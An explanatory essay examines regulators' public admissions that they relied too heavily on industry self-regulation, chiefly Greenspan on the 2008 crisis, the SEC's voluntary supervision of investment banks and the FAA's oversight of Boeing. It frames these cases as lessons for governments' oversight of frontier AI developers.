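# Regulators who admitted relying too much on industry self-regulation, and what their cases say about frontier AI oversight

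## What the regulators relied on and what they admitted

Governments seldom regulate an industry without its help, and few outsiders notice this arrangement until it fails. Aircraft makers do much of the testing for their own safety certificates, and oil companies write the drilling plans that officials approve. For several years, large American investment banks could choose whether a federal agency supervised their parent companies.

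After several large failures since 2008, senior officials publicly admitted that they or their agencies had trusted firms too much. The best known is Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for 18 years. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, he told a congressional committee that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to make them protect themselves. Two heads of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, later made admissions about the aircraft maker Boeing: Stephen Dickson in 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, and Michael Whitaker in 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Christopher Cox, who chaired the US markets regulator, made such an admission about investment banks, President Barack Obama about offshore oil drilling, and Haruki Madarame, head of Japan's Nuclear Safety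 Commission, about nuclear power. They had relied on firms in different ways, and some conceded much more than others.

### Forms of reliance

Under *self-regulation*, firms or their associations set, check or enforce the rules that govern their own conduct. Japan's electric utilities came close to this before the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011. Madarame said that the utilities proposed the least expensive safety standards and the authorities approved them, as Eco-Business reported in *Nuclear Safety Commission chief criticizes Japan's safety regulations*.

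Under *voluntary supervision*, a public agency oversees firms that join by choice and can leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Cox's agency, supervised the parent companies of large investment banks this way under a programme it adopted in 2004.

Under *delegation*, the firm cannot opt out of the regulator's rules, but the regulator authorises the firm's own employees to make findings or issue approvals in the regulator's name. The standard example is Boeing staff who do certification work on Boeing aircraft for the FAA. *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, a paper from the think tank Brookings, describes another, in which the US Department of Agriculture has let slaughterhouse employees take over parts of hog inspection.

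A *backstop* is a public authority able to impose penalties or stop an activity when self-regulation fails. The FAA acted as one in 2024, when it barred Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX until the agency was satisfied that the company could do so safely. But a backstop is of little use without a rule to enforce. For years Boeing had voluntarily run a safety management system, a formal routine for finding and dealing with hazards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing transcript, *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing* (2025), Whitaker told senators that the FAA had no compulsory standards to impose on the system while it was voluntary.

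*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. An official who hopes to work for the industry later has a reason to go easy on it now. Brookings describes an FAA head of aviation safety who left for a trade group that advocated for Boeing and then returned to the agency. Such a career creates a risk of capture but doesn't prove that it occurred.

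Capture and over-reliance are separate faults, although they often occur together. Obama alleged both in a press conference after the 2010 BP oil spill (The White House, *Deepwater BP Oil Spill*, 2010). He spoke of corruption at the agency that regulated offshore drilling, and he also pointed to a law that gave officials 30 days to review an oil company's exploration plan. Even honest officials could not complete an environmental study in that time, so the agency routinely waived it.

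### Why regulators rely on firms

The plainest reason for relying on firms is that they know more about their own business. Greenspan told Congress this in 2008, even as he conceded his mistake. He had spent 18 years as a regulator and ten at a major international bank, and in his experience the bank's loan officers knew far more about their borrowers' risks than the best regulators at the Federal Reserve could. His testimony is in *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's transcript of the hearing. Obama faced a harder version of the problem after the Deepwater Horizon accident. Within days, he asked his defence secretary and his top military officer what equipment they had that the oil companies lacked for stopping a leak a mile under the sea. They had nothing better than BP's, so the government had to work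 through the company that had caused the spill.

A regulator that wants to match a manufacturer's knowledge also has to compete for the same engineers, and the manufacturer usually pays more. According to a 2013 government report cited by Brookings, people outside the FAA performed over 90 per cent of certification tasks. Brookings notes that this is not a scandal in itself, since Congress had authorised the practice on condition that the FAA monitored it. But the Department of Transportation later concluded that the agency did not have enough staff to certify airliners.

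Checking everything would also take time that neither companies nor politicians like to lose. Boeing was reportedly under pressure to win approval of the 737 MAX quickly so as to keep pace with its European rival Airbus. The 30-day limit on drilling reviews was a deadline that Congress itself had written into law. Even at the 2024 hearing on Boeing's safety failures, one senator asked Whitaker for a month-by-month path back to the production levels that airlines wanted. (Whitaker said there was none, and that his talks with Boeing had been about safety measures.)

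Another argument is that official oversight can weaken private checking. John Snow, a former US Treasury secretary who testified beside Greenspan, had once opposed regulating energy derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on energy prices. Asked why, he said that traders who see a government seal of approval on a market have less reason to investigate the people they deal with. On this view, light public supervision could leave a market with less total scrutiny than before. The worry is coherent, but it assumes that private scrutiny was effective, which the events of 2008 had put in doubt.

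All of these reasons assume that the firm itself suffers if it gets things wrong, because expertise protects the public only where the expert has some motive to use it that way. Brookings reports that some analysts thought delegation was especially safe in aviation. Crashes tend to come soon after the error, and investigators trace them to whoever was responsible, so a manufacturer that skimps on safety suffers for it. The Boeing crashes happened even though the company had those incentives.

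Obama said that BP wanted the well capped as badly as anyone did, because the leak was ruining its business, but that it had no similar interest in telling the government how much oil was escaping. A firm can want the same outcome as the public without wanting to disclose the information that a regulator at a distance depends on.

An agency hands work over to a firm because it lacks the knowledge or staff to do it, and for the same reason it will struggle to tell whether the firm has done the work well. An independent task force concluded that this had happened with the 737 MAX. It found that the FAA would probably have examined the system behind the crashes more closely if its staff had understood the technical details better.

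Regulators nonetheless commonly rely on self-regulation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has long excused employers from routine inspections if they take approved safety measures of their own, and the Environmental Protection Agency has run several programmes that let companies devise their own ways of complying. Brookings expects agencies to keep delegating because they sometimes need private expertise, and thinks the practical task is to identify when delegation goes wrong.

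### What counts as an admission

An admission, unlike a finding by outside investigators, comes from someone who was responsible for the oversight, and it names reliance on industry as the error. Many statements that sound like admissions lack one of these elements. Henry Waxman, the congressman who chaired the 2008 hearing, said that regulators had become "enablers rather than enforcers", which is harsher than anything the witnesses said about themselves, but he was mostly judging other people. Snow expressed regret about his own record, but for failing to get more oversight rather than for relying on industry. He had tried to persuade Congress to put a stronger regulator over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that investors believed the government would stand behind.

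Dickson only narrowly passes the test. When a senator pressed him to say who had made mistakes, he answered that Boeing had and that the FAA had "made mistakes in its oversight", according to *Air Safety Regulator, Boeing Made Mistakes on 737 MAX* (Insurance Journal, 2020). He did not say outright that the agency had trusted Boeing too much. But the FAA had largely handed the work it was overseeing to Boeing's own employees, so his answer is at least partly about reliance.

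The important difference among the statements that do pass is how much the speaker conceded. Greenspan's statement amounts to an admission that his theory was wrong. He had believed for 40 years that lenders would guard their own capital and watch the firms they dealt with, and he told the committee that he had found "a flaw" in that model of the world. This admission has implications well beyond the case that prompted it, because the same theory justified leaving other markets alone. Greenspan did not take it that far. When asked whether he had been wrong about regulation, he replied "Partially" and went on to defend most derivatives.

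Cox made the narrower concession that the arrangement was flawed. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he called the supervision of investment banks "fundamentally flawed from the beginning" because the banks could opt in or out. An official can say this without revising any belief about how banks behave. Such a concession can also support a request for more power, and Cox did ask Congress for the legal authority he said his agency lacked. Madarame's testimony was similar. According to the news agency AP, he told the committee that the nuclear safety guidelines had "various flaws" and had set aside the risks of massive tsunamis and long power failures.

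Whitaker admitted that the FAA did not look closely enough. He called its approach "too hands off, too focused on paperwork audits", and his remedy was to put more inspectors on the factory floor. An official can admit this without giving up the theory or the legal arrangement. Whitaker conceded the least of the three, but his diagnosis may still be correct, and a more sweeping admission can be mistaken.

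Obama's admission is hard to classify. He said he had been wrong to believe that oil companies were ready for the worst case, which is a mistaken belief about facts rather than a theory of why companies would be ready. In the same hour, he also blamed the law, the agency's culture and the slow pace of his own administration's reforms.

Whose policy the official was faulting also matters. Greenspan was talking about a view he had championed. Cox was not at the SEC when it adopted the programme he condemned. According to The Japan Times' *Nuclear safety boss faults agency, utilities* (2012), Madarame apologised but blamed bureaucrats and utilities, and he stressed how briefly he had led the commission when a panel member suggested that he was the most questionable person of all. Dickson accepted that the FAA had made mistakes but, in the same hearing, rejected the charge that it was obstructing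 investigators, Reuters reported in *FAA chief admits agency, Boeing made mistakes on 737 MAX* (2020).

| Official | Date | What the regulator relied on | What the official conceded | What the official did not concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Cox, SEC chairman | 26 September 2008, in an SEC statement | Investment banks' willingness to accept supervision they could leave | Voluntary regulation "does not work" | That the SEC's own conduct was the root problem; he traced the main findings against it to missing legal authority |
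| Alan Greenspan, former Federal Reserve chairman | 23 October 2008, before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform | Banks' self-interest in protecting their shareholders | He was mistaken to presume that it would suffice | That most derivatives needed regulation; that he had ignored a colleague's warning about abusive lending |
| Barack Obama, US president | 27 May 2010, at a press conference at the White House | Oil companies' claims that they could handle a worst-case accident | He was "wrong" to believe they were prepared | That he had accepted the claims blindly; that domestic drilling should end |
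| Haruki Madarame, head of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission | 15 February 2012, before a parliamentary committee, as AP reported | Safety standards that the utilities themselves proposed | The guidelines were flawed and too loose | That he was chiefly to blame |
| Stephen Dickson, FAA administrator | 17 June 2020, before a Senate committee, as Reuters reported | Boeing employees' safety analysis of their own aircraft | The FAA "made mistakes in its oversight" | That the FAA was stonewalling investigations |
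| Michael Whitaker, FAA administrator | 13 June 2024, before the Senate Commerce Committee | Boeing's quality control, which the FAA checked mostly through paperwork | The FAA was "too hands off" and inspected too little | That delegation was itself a mistake; his opening statement promised only an analysis of possible reforms |

Governments now face the same choice with the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump presented the accord as a way for the industry to police itself.

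## Trusting banks to protect themselves: Greenspan and the 2008 crisis

Of the officials who admitted relying on an industry, Greenspan had the most complete theory of why this was safe. In his theory, a bank's shareholders lose their money if it fails, so they want managers who avoid ruinous loans, and those managers employ loan officers who know the borrowers. The bank's lenders and trading partners also stand to lose, so they watch it and charge it more or take their business elsewhere if it grows reckless. A bank that wants to borrow cheaply therefore lends prudently, and a government examiner with less information can add little.

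Greenspan called this monitoring *counterparty surveillance* (a counterparty is the other party to a financial contract) and told Waxman's committee that it was a "central pillar" of stable markets. The theory appeals largely because it doesn't require bankers to care about the public. But it works only if the people who would lose from a failure can see the risk and expect to bear it.

In the years before 2008, lenders made subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records, and sold them to securitisers, firms that pool loans and sell claims on the repayments to investors. Greenspan testified that investors' demand was so strong that many lenders and securitisers expected to sell the loans before their own shareholders could lose anything. They therefore had no reason to check whether borrowers could pay. The investors could have checked, but they relied on credit rating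 agencies, whose ratings were far too generous. The industry's risk models were also flawed, because they drew mostly on data from the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria".

### The exchange with Waxman

Waxman began his questioning on 23 October 2008 by reading Greenspan his own past statements, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In 1994 Greenspan had told Congress that nothing about federal regulation made it superior to market regulation. In 1997 he said he saw no need for government to regulate privately traded derivatives. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had manipulated electricity markets, he wrote to the Senate to oppose new rules on derivatives. Waxman then asked Greenspan whether he had been wrong.

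After answering "Partially", Greenspan separated derivatives from the rest of the problem. He said contracts on interest rates and exchange rates moved risk from people who could not absorb it to people who could, and were still working well. He made an exception for credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. Their share of the derivatives market rose from about 2 per cent in 2000 to over 10 per cent by 2008.

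This defence has some force, since the losses of 2008 came from mortgages and default swaps rather than from currency contracts. However, a law that exempts derivatives as a class also exempts the kinds that are still too small for anyone to notice. Congress passed such a law in 2000, and default swaps grew up under it. (Cox, testifying beside Greenspan, asked Congress to close that gap.)

Waxman then asked where the mistake lay, and Greenspan said he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. He added that he still did not fully understand why it had failed to, and that he would change his views once he did.

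A few minutes later, Waxman asked whether Greenspan's ideology had pushed him into decisions that he now regretted. Greenspan said that everyone needs an ideology, that the question is whether it is accurate, and that he had found a flaw in his. He said he did not know "how significant or permanent" the flaw was. He replied "Precisely" when Waxman suggested that his view of the world had turned out not to be right.

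Greenspan had answered a question about decisions with a statement about theory. He did not name any decision at the Federal Reserve in the exchange that he would have made differently, and when Waxman suggested one, he disputed it.

### The unused power over abusive mortgages

Waxman was referring to a decision about the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994. John Tierney, another member of the committee, read out part of the act, under which the Federal Reserve Board "shall prohibit" mortgage refinancing practices that it finds to be associated with abusive lending, or that are otherwise against the borrower's interest. This power was valuable because it covered mortgage lenders in general, including the many that no federal agency examined. The word "shall" made using it a duty, but the duty largely depended on the Board first making a finding, so a Board that didn't look for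 abuse could avoid having to act.

The Board tightened its rules in 2001, but only for the most expensive loans. Tierney estimated that this left out about 99 per cent of subprime mortgages. The new rules did not deal with low introductory rates that later jumped, or with penalties for borrowers who tried to refinance before that happened.

Edward Gramlich, a Board member, went to Greenspan's office in 2000 to talk about predatory lending, but accounts differ on what he asked for. Waxman said Gramlich had urged Greenspan to write rules under the 1994 Act, as two government departments had also suggested. Tierney said Gramlich had asked Greenspan to send bank examiners to investigate. Greenspan questioned Waxman's version. He agreed that the two had talked and that he had doubted the idea would succeed, but said he had expected a Board subcommittee to bring forward proposals. When none came,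 he assumed its members did not think the matter serious enough. He also said he had voted for virtually every regulatory action that came before the Board. Waxman replied that Greenspan never had to vote on rules he did not put before it.

Gramlich had died by then and could not give his side. In public, he did not oppose subprime lending, and following his advice would not have meant closing the market down. His speech *Predatory Lending* (Gramlich, 2000), from the same spring, began with the good news that mortgage lending to low-income home buyers had risen nearly 75 per cent in five years. In a later paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, he noted that about 88 per cent of subprime borrowers were keeping up their payments, and he thought it would be strange to bring back legal limits on interest rates or to abolish securitisation.

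Greenspan also knew about the problem from elsewhere. He criticised predatory lending himself in a speech in March 2000, and Consumers Union (2000), an advocacy group, responded the same day by asking when the rules and enforcement would follow. Naked Capitalism (2007), a finance blog, later pointed out that another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had used the 1994 Act to monitor subprime lending while the Federal Reserve chose not to. (The Comptroller's office is hardly a model, since Waxman accused it of blocking states that tried to protect borrowers.)

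Greenspan's best argument against a ban was that it would have been hard to draft. His staff had concluded that perhaps 10 per cent of the practices in question were self-evidently unfair and deceptive, and that judging the rest would take something like a jury trial. A vague ban might have deterred lenders from making sound loans as well as bad ones.

But in July 2008, under Greenspan's successor Ben Bernanke, the Board used the same 1994 power to get around this difficulty. Its new rule covered mortgages priced well above the market, which for an ordinary first mortgage meant at least 1.5 percentage points above the average rate for borrowers with good credit. Lenders making these loans had to verify the borrower's income and assets and could not ignore the borrower's ability to repay. The Board no longer had to decide which loans were deceptive, because the rule relied mainly on a price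 threshold and a repayment test. The rule took effect in October 2009, after the subprime market had almost disappeared.

It is less certain that the same rule would have prevented the crisis if the Board had adopted it in 2001. It would have stopped many of the loans that lenders made without checking incomes, but it would not have kept investors from overpaying for other assets. Greenspan also argued that regulators fail because they cannot forecast, and told the committee that being right 60 per cent of the time would be exceptionally good. The episode weakens that defence, because a regulator can require lenders to check whether borrowers have an income without forecasting house prices.

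### What Greenspan said later

In April 2010 Greenspan testified again, this time to a commission that Congress had set up to find the causes of the crisis. He said that in his 21 years in government he had been right 70 per cent of the time and wrong 30 per cent (CNNMoney, 2010). He no longer accepted that ideology had influenced his decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan defends Fed's handling of subprime mortgage market*, he said that he had run his office "as required by law" and had no discretion to apply his own beliefs.

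This is consistent with what he said in 2008 if he held a false theory but did not act on it. It is harder to reconcile with the 1994 Act, which required the Board to ban abusive practices. PBS's *Greenspan Defends Fed's Role in Run-Up to Crisis* reports another defence. He said that he had warned about exotic loans in 1999, 2001 and 2004, and that if the Federal Reserve had tried to restrain the housing boom, Congress "would have clamped down on us". That is plausible, because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes. But it is an argument about political courage, and it does not show what he would have done if Congress had been willing.

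His written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that June show how he had revised his theory. He now thought that banks needed more capital, which is the shareholders' own money and the first to be lost. He estimated very roughly that it should rise from 10 to 14 per cent of assets. He based this on how far the price of insuring banks' debts fell when the government announced its rescue programme, which gave him a rough idea of how much extra safety the market had wanted.

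He also argued that subprime mortgages were only the trigger, because investors had been underpricing nearly every kind of risk. In spring 2007, some of the riskiest corporate bonds yielded less than five percentage points more than US government debt, compared with as much as 25 points in 2000. He added that the largest companies to fail, including Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG, were outside the Federal Reserve's oversight. The Federal Reserve did not supervise these companies, but the Board could have used the 1994 Act to write rules for the lenders whose mortgages they bought.

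Higher capital requirements suited Greenspan's older beliefs. They make shareholders put more money at risk and still rely on shareholders' self-interest, so examiners don't have to judge loans better than the bank's own staff. Greenspan had come to think that owners need more at risk, but he had changed his mind much less about whether putting owners' money at risk is the right safeguard.

Greenspan moved further from the admission in later years. In a 2011 *Financial Times* article, he attacked the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation, arguing that regulators can never get more than a glimpse of how a modern financial system works. In his 2013 *Foreign Affairs* essay "Never Saw It Coming", he blamed economists' models for leaving out irrational fear and euphoria, so the mistake he described was now more about human psychology than about trusting banks.

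### Why shareholders may prefer a reckless bank

Economists had long known that the theory could fail even if everyone acted rationally. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they have invested, and others bear any further loss.

Suppose a bank holds assets worth 100, funded by 4 of shareholders' equity and 96 of debt. It can earn 1 for certain, or take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of earning 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. If the gamble fails, the first 4 of the loss wipes out the shareholders, and the creditors bear the remaining 16 unless the government rescues them with public money.

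| Who gains or loses | Safe choice | Gamble succeeds (90%) | Gamble fails (10%) | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +1 | +3 | −4 | +2.3 |
| Creditors or the public | 0 | 0 | −16 | −1.6 |
| Everyone together | +1 | +3 | −20 | +0.7 |

The gamble is worth less than the safe choice to everyone together (0.7 against 1), but much more to the shareholders (2.3 against 1). A bank that faithfully served its shareholders would therefore take it.

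Counterparty surveillance ought to correct this. Creditors who understood the gamble would demand about 1.8 in extra interest whenever it succeeded, to make up for their losses when it failed. That would cut the shareholders' average gain to 0.7, so they would choose safety. This fails if creditors don't know about the gamble, or if they expect the government to cover their losses. Greenspan conceded in his 2010 testimony that markets had come to expect a taxpayer rescue of every significant financial institution.

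Capital substitutes for creditors' vigilance. In this example, shareholders with 14 of equity instead of 4 would still gamble, but with 17 they would bear enough of the loss to be indifferent between the two choices. The numbers are invented and don't show how much capital real banks should hold, but they do show that the right amount depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. A regulator who sets capital requirements therefore has to judge the bank's assets. Greenspan similarly complained in his written answers that international rules treated Greek government debt as no riskier than American.

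### Why the firms ruined their own shareholders

Limited liability explains why a bank might gamble at other people's expense, but it does not fully explain why banks failed to protect their own shareholders, which is what shocked Greenspan. In the example, the gamble is a good one for the owners, even though it sometimes ruins them. But the mortgage securities of 2006 were often a bad deal even for their buyers. Either the banks' managers gained from bets that hurt the owners, or they did not understand what they were buying.

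*The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, supports the first explanation. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took about $1.4 billion out of the firm in cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took about $1 billion. The executives kept their bonuses, and these sums were much larger than the value of the shares they had held at the start, so they came out well ahead even though their remaining shares collapsed.

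Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz reached a different conclusion in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), which covered nearly 100 banks. Banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. They should have done better if badly designed pay had caused the losses. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more stock options did no worse than others. The chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crash. On average they lost more than $30 million each on the shares they held, and the median loss was over $5 million.

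Both findings can be true, since an executive can profit over eight years and still lose a fortune in the last one. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz provide better evidence about the cause. They compared many banks and found no sign of the pattern that the pay explanation predicts. Bebchuk and his co-authors show that executives at two failed firms could gain from risks that ended in ruin, but not that they took the risks for that reason. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study provides little evidence about lower-level traders and mortgage salesmen, whose bonuses may have mattered more. For top executives, honest misjudgement looks like the better explanation.

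If so, this is worse for self-regulation than greed would be. A regulator can try to correct greed by changing how firms pay people, but a belief shared by the firms, their creditors and the rating agencies is much harder to correct. Executives with a large personal stake have a reason to be careful, but they can still misjudge where the danger is.

### The case against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

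Many Republicans and some economists blamed the government instead. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought mortgages from lenders, and the housing department set them targets for financing lower-income buyers. These critics argued that the targets created the demand for bad loans, and that self-interest failed to protect the banks only because policy had distorted the market.

In 2008 Greenspan told Waxman that the two companies were a significant factor but not the primary cause. In 2010 he gave them much more weight. HousingWire's *Greenspan says subprime securitization triggered financial crisis* quotes him saying they had paid "whatever price was necessary" to meet their targets. The Washington Times (2010) called him the most prominent figure yet to support the Republican charge.

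Waxman and Greenspan measured the companies' role differently. Waxman said they had bought only 2.9 per cent of subprime loans in 2006, at the height of the boom, and 13.7 per cent in 2007. Those figures understate their role, because the companies bought many of the loans indirectly, as securities. Waxman acknowledged this and put their share of the subprime securities market at under 25 per cent in 2006. In his written answers, Greenspan counted subprime securities that investors bought and kept, and estimated the companies' share at 42 per cent in 2003 and 49 per cent in 2004. But he had told the House committee that loans made in 2004 and before had mostly held up. He argued that early demand from the two companies had used up the supply of sound borrowers and pushed lenders towards weaker ones. That could be right, though by 2005 private buyers around the world were also pushing lenders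 towards weaker borrowers.

The commission split over the question. In its final report of January 2011, the six members appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed, among other things, decades of reliance on self-regulation, which they said Greenspan had championed. They thought Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause. As evidence, they compared borrowers with similarly weak credit scores. By the end of 2008, 6.2 per cent of those whose loans the two companies had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments, compared with 28.3 per cent of those whose loans were in private securities.

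In a solo dissent, Peter Wallison, one of four Republican appointees, argued that the crisis would not have happened without government housing policy, which had helped create about 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, roughly half of all mortgages in the country. That figure depends on a broad definition of risk. When the commission cited a similar number to Greenspan and called the loans bad, he replied that there was nothing inherently bad about such mortgages and that the subprime market had worked well until about 2003.

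The other three Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, rejected Wallison's explanation as too narrow and the majority's as too broad. They pointed out that several European countries also had housing bubbles and bank failures, under different regulators and without Fannie Mae. This is the more serious challenge to treating Greenspan's admission as a full explanation, because if banks failed under both strict and light supervision, American faith in banks' self-interest can't have been the only cause.

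Trusting banks to protect themselves can still have been one cause of the crisis. Lehman Brothers and European banks bought subprime securities because they misjudged the risk, not because a housing target obliged them to. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also owned by private shareholders, and Snow told the committee that the government's apparent backing had encouraged the companies to borrow at an extraordinary rate and buy whatever they could. Government policy played a large part in that, but through a familiar mechanism in which creditors who expect a rescue stop watching the borrower.

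### The repairs

In his 2008 testimony Greenspan said, with evident reluctance, that he saw no choice but to make firms that package loans into securities keep a meaningful part of the securities they issued. Congress included this requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act. Under the rule six agencies adopted in 2014, these firms must generally keep at least 5 per cent of the credit risk and may not hedge it.

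The rule has a large exemption for the market that led to it. Firms don't have to keep any of the risk if the loans are "qualified residential mortgages". In 2011 the agencies proposed to limit this category to loans on which the buyer put down 20 per cent of the price. Lenders and housing groups objected that this would shut out too many families, and the final definition has no minimum down payment. It does exclude many of the worst products of the boom, such as loans without proof of income. The agencies reviewed the exemption in 2021 and did not change it.

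Even without the exemption, a 5 per cent retention requirement might have done little in 2006. The commission noted that much of the mortgage risk had ended up with several large financial firms instead of spreading to other investors, so those firms had far more than a token share at stake. Requiring sellers to keep some of the risk helps when they know the loans are bad and don't care, but not when they believe the loans are good.

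Dodd-Frank also moved the Federal Reserve's power over abusive mortgages to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose only job was to protect borrowers and other customers. This responded to the Gramlich episode, because the officials handling consumer complaints would no longer have to divide their attention with interest rates and bank solvency. Congress tried to protect the bureau from political pressure by funding it from the Federal Reserve's earnings rather than through annual budgets.

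The bureau operated for well over a decade and, according to *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), returned more than $21 billion to consumers. That press release, from the Oregon Attorney General, who sued to defend the bureau, also says the Trump administration halted the bureau's work in 2025 and tried to lay off about 90 per cent of its staff. In November 2025 the bureau announced that it would stop asking the Federal Reserve for money. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) explains that government lawyers read "earnings" in the bureau's funding statute as profits after interest costs, and concluded that the Federal Reserve, which was then making a loss, had nothing to give.

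Three federal judges have rejected that reading, the latest on 25 September 2026. After the first ruling, the bureau asked for $145 million and received it in January, according to Law360's *National Treasury Employees Union, et al v. Russell Vought, et al*. In a separate dispute over staff, an appeals court in June blocked a plan for immediate cuts. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) put the cuts at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) put them at around half of the remaining staff. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) notes that the order left open the main question of how far a president may shrink the agency without Congress. Mass layoffs are now on hold until the Senate confirms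 a permanent director, Berry (2026) reported in July in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*.

So the bureau still exists and has money, but it does much less. In *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), Ballard Spahr, a law firm that follows the industry, describes the bureau's enforcement as still curtailed and expects private lawyers and state officials to take over some of the work.

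The law that funds the bureau has a loophole much like the one in the 1994 Act. The Act required the Federal Reserve to ban practices that its Board found abusive, and the funding law requires it to pay the bureau whatever the director finds reasonably necessary. Under either law, an official who did not believe in the task could hold it up by not making the finding. The judge in Oregon ruled in September that the director has a duty to request the money.

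## Voluntary supervision and the banks' own risk models

The SEC had almost no power over the parent companies of the big investment banks, unlike the Federal Reserve, which made little use of a power it already had over mortgage lenders. In 2004 the SEC offered to let a group's brokerage arm calculate its capital with its own risk models if the parent company let the SEC supervise the whole group.

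### The bargain of 2004

The SEC had long regulated broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. But a broker-dealer was only one part of an investment bank. Lehman Brothers had over 200 significant subsidiaries, and the SEC had no statutory authority over 193 of them, as Cox (2008) told the House in *Testimony Concerning the Role of Federal Regulators*. Trouble in any of these subsidiaries could spread to the broker-dealer. The SEC had seen something similar when the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990.

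The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 kept companies that owned commercial banks under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision. It created a voluntary scheme for investment banks, but the four largest could not use it because they owned certain specialised banks. Only one firm, Lazard, ever signed up (Cox, 2008, *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference*).

The SEC therefore worked through the one rule it controlled, the net capital rule, which requires a broker-dealer to hold enough liquid assets to repay customers and creditors if it closes. To allow for falling prices, the rule deducts a fixed percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security the firm owns. The 2004 amendment, *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, let large firms replace these haircuts with the output of their own mathematical models. In return, the parent company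 had to consent to supervision as a "consolidated supervised entity".

Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined the SEC's programme in 2004 and 2005. Two attractions were lower capital charges and a way to satisfy a European Union directive that required foreign financial groups to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group. Otherwise they faced restrictions in Europe, such as extra capital charges or having to set up a separate European holding company. European regulators accepted the SEC's programme as equivalent to their own.

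The parents let SEC inspectors examine their books, reported on their finances regularly and calculated a capital ratio for the whole group. They also had to keep enough cash and easily sold securities to last a year without unsecured loans (those backed only by the borrower's promise to repay). For the first time, the SEC could see risks that a bank had booked outside its broker-dealer.

The SEC expected the models to produce lower capital charges than the haircuts did, so it added a safeguard. A participating broker-dealer needed at least $1 billion of capital before deductions for risk and had to warn the agency if that capital fell below $5 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described these terms in 2009. It noted that the SEC also expected each parent company to keep its capital at 10 per cent or more of its risk-weighted assets,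 a total in which riskier assets count for more. The 10 per cent figure was a threshold for notifying the SEC, not a formal requirement.

### How Bear Stearns passed its tests and failed

By its own figures, Bear Stearns stayed above the 10 per cent threshold throughout its time in the programme, including the week it collapsed in March 2008. It also held more than the required $5 billion of liquid assets. Those assets fell from $12 billion on Thursday 13 March to $2 billion by the end of Friday. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm that Sunday, with financing from the Federal Reserve.

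The liquidity test was designed for a crisis in which a firm could no longer get unsecured loans but could still borrow against good collateral. In March, however, lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even when it offered securities issued by government-backed agencies. Cox said that no bank regulator anywhere had planned for this.

The SEC's Office of Inspector General found in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that by late 2006 Bear Stearns was running a 60-day cash test that did not assume secured lending would remain available. Greenspan would have expected this, since he thought banks knew their own risks best. But Bear Stearns collapsed even though it knew about the danger, and the SEC kept its less realistic test.

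The inspector general's harshest findings concern warning signs that SEC staff saw and did little about. Before Bear Stearns joined the programme, the staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded the firm's own limits, but they did not try to make it cut back. They also knew that its risk managers were short-staffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgages, which were central to its business. In 2005 the firm showed the SEC a list of proposed stress scenarios, most of them about the housing market. The inspector general's outside expert, the finance professor Albert Kyle, found no evidence that the firm ran these scenarios or discussed them with the SEC until 2007.

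Banks commonly measure trading risk by *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. Kyle also found that Bear Stearns used its value-at-risk figures more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk, and that its traders appear to have used different models to hedge their positions. Some of the figures the SEC received therefore played little part in the firm's internal judgement, which the SEC was relying on.

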